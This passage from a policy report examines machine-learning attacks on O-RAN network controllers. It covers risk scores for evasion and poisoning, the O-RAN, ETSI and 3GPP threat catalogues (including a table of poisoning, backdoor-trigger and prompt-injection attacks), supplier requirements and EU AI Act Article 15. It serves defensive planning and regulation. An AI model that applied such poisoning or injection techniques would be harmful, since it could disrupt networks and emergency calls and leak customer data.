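The method is less precise than the decimals suggest, because its inputs are opinions. Habler and colleagues assumed that the attacker could know the model because O-RAN software is open. They also gave the model credit for online evaluation because a commercial product would probably have it, although the software they studied did not. An operator with a privately trained model would answer some of these questions differently.

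The evasion score of 7.29 also depends on an impact grade of 10, which means that the attack makes the model wrong for every input. But a phone mainly controls its own measurements. If the attack affects only inputs that the attacker chooses, Habler and colleagues grade the impact as 6, and the score falls to 4.37, which would make poisoning clearly the greater risk.

Averaging the capabilities can also give a high score to an attack that cannot work. If an attack needs five capabilities, and the attacker has four of them completely and the fifth not at all, the average is 0.8. The tool avoids this in some cases. For example, it gives a score of zero to evasion attacks that need the model's confidence scores, because a phone can detect only whether the network has moved it to another cell.

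The method is still useful for setting priorities and for showing the assumptions behind them. Its last step is to choose defences, first by whether they address the attack and then by their cost and the access they require. Suggested defences against poisoning of the traffic-steering model include cleaning the data and adding a separate detector. An operator that bought a sealed xApp could not use any defence that changes the model's training.

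### Evidence from operating networks

Records of past attacks would be a better guide to likelihood than graded opinions. The experiments discussed so far don't provide such records, because none attacked a commercial network while it served customers. They show that certain attacks work under test conditions, but not how often anyone attempts them.

In its annual security update, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reports that successful attacks on telecommunications by malicious insiders working for nation states increased in 2024. This makes an attacker with inside access more plausible, although the update does not link those attacks to machine-learning models.

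To document an attack on a control model, investigators would need to show that the model made a harmful decision, that somebody had altered its inputs or training data, and that the alteration caused the decision. They would need the exact version of the model and the measurements it read at the time. O-RAN's mandatory security logs would help because they include the time of each event and the equipment that generated it, but investigators cannot replay a decision from those two facts alone.

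A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody had tried to attack a RIC. Few RICs are used outside laboratories, and a successful attack on one could be mistaken for an ordinary error. The O-RAN Alliance runs a public programme for reporting vulnerabilities, but it covers the alliance's specifications and its open-source community's prototype software, not models that operators train themselves.

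### Threat catalogues and studies

The O-RAN Alliance's threat catalogue covered over 160 threats in early 2025. The alliance's security group added 39 of them in 2024 after studying attacks on machine learning, using lists from the security organization OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The additions include poisoning, altered inputs, model inversion, membership inference and model theft.

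The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat catalogue, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), explains that the alliance reclassified it from a specification to a technical report because it contains no binding requirements. It assesses the likelihood and severity of each threat, and the alliance uses these assessments to decide what to require elsewhere. Version 8.0 followed in February 2026.

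ETSI's 2025 report TR 104 051 is also only informative. It is organized by how operators use models, and lists possible attacks for each use.

| Use | Attack | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Small changes to a series of measurements, or malicious activity labelled as harmless in training | The model treats an attack as normal |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Staff make the wrong repair or overlook a second attack |
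| Predicting hardware failure | Smooth changes to measurements | False alarms or missed failures |
| Managing handovers | Changes to a series of measurements | Phones move to worse cells |
| Balancing load | Poisoning with a trigger | The model overloads chosen cells |
| Repairing faults automatically | Poisoned training data | A repair leaves a known weakness open |
| Sorting customer tickets | Prompt injection | Private data leak, or customers receive false answers |

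The ETSI guidance is a useful checklist for an operator that knows which models it runs but not which attacks to worry about. It does not rank the attacks, and some of its advice is questionable. For poisoned fault-diagnosis models, ETSI recommends training with adversarial samples, which defends against altered inputs, not false training records.

3GPP publishes its studies as technical reports, separately from its technical specifications. ETSI's bibliography includes three 3GPP security studies, on machine learning in the 5G RAN, AI-based services in 5G and network automation. 3GPP has also specified how base stations exchange data for machine learning used in energy saving, load balancing and handovers. According to ETSI, the data identify phones only by temporary identifiers, and third parties have no access to the data. This helps protect privacy but does not prevent false measurements.

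6G standards are at an early stage, but an advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has already studied the risks. An FCC public notice (2026) scheduled a vote on the council's report for 24 March, and press coverage followed in April. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) lists algorithm manipulation, biased decisions and system-level failures among the risks.

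The council recommends that the industry write formal security standards for AI in critical communications networks and analyze 6G threats in detail, so that standards bodies could base binding requirements on the analysis. It also wants 3GPP's 6G standards to align with O-RAN's specifications. Ericsson's *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security* summarizes these recommendations. Ericsson is a supplier and says it played a leading role in the study. The council only advises the FCC, so its report creates no legal duties.

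An earlier report from the same council addressed AI in existing networks and warned that operators need to secure training data, models and their parameters (quoted in Friedman, 2025, *FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI*). The *Open RAN Security Report*, which the Australian government hosts, lists poisoning of machine-learning systems as an open challenge.

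### What O-RAN requires of suppliers

The O-RAN Alliance sets its requirements in a separate specification. Its latest security update (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026) lists 14 mandatory items for machine-learning security, up from eight a year earlier. They include adversarial training, differential privacy, protecting the integrity of models and preventing data poisoning. The additions include model ensembles, explainable models and retraining.

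"Mandatory" here means that a product conforms to the specification only if it meets the requirement. The alliance is an industry body and cannot fine a supplier. Its requirements become enforceable when an operator writes them into a contract or a government adopts them.

Requirements like these also need precise tests. A supplier could truthfully claim to have used adversarial training even if the alterations were too small to matter, or differential privacy even if ε was too large to protect anyone. To make these claims meaningful, an operator can specify the attacker, the budget or ε, and the greatest loss of service it will accept.

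The alliance publishes test specifications alongside the requirements. Its 2025 update describes new or revised tests for protocols, interfaces, xApps and the environments where applications run. Conventional tests of this kind can show that an xApp rejects an invalid certificate, but not that its model resists a false value in an otherwise valid measurement.

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), published in June, reproduces version 7.0 of the O-RAN Alliance's tests. The alliance had reached version 9.0 in February 2025, and version 12.0 followed a year later. An operator that cites the 2025 ETSI edition in a contract would be asking for the older tests.

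The alliance is also setting up a certification programme with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, so that independent testers can check products. Its plans for 2026 cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management system, but not the near-real-time RIC. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* (2026) includes the scheme for the radio unit, with security requirements and test cases. In the O-RAN design that Habler and colleagues analyzed, the radio unit is the only component that cannot host machine learning. The scheme for the management system will be more relevant to rApps, because that system contains the non-real-time RIC.

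A certificate also covers only the version that the testers examined, so the operator would have to repeat the robustness tests after each retraining.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law and addresses these attacks by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their providers have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

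- **data poisoning**
- **model poisoning**, which here means tampering with pre-trained components
- **adversarial examples**, the Act's term for adversarial inputs
- **confidentiality attacks**, which would include model inversion and membership inference
- **flaws in the model** itself

The article sets no maximum success rate for an attack, and "where appropriate" leaves room for judgment about which measures a system needs. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. An energy-saving model that retrains on the results of its own decisions has a similar feedback problem.

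These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and running in a mobile network does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Its explanatory text describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

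On this reading, a model that controls fire protection in an operator's data centre would probably be high-risk, while a model that only detects network intrusions would not. A traffic-steering xApp or an energy-saving rApp would usually not be high-risk either, because its purpose is to improve performance or save power. However, the Act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people, and a controller that switched off the only cell in reach could prevent an emergency call. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose and the consequences of its failure, so an operator needs to assess each controller against the current, amended text.

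Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, normally the company that develops the system or places it on the market under its own name. An operator can be the provider if it builds its own controller or substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought, so it is important to agree in advance who may retrain a model and how.

The EU has postponed the start of the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an operator that wants a supplier to meet the standard in Article 15 has to put it in the contract.
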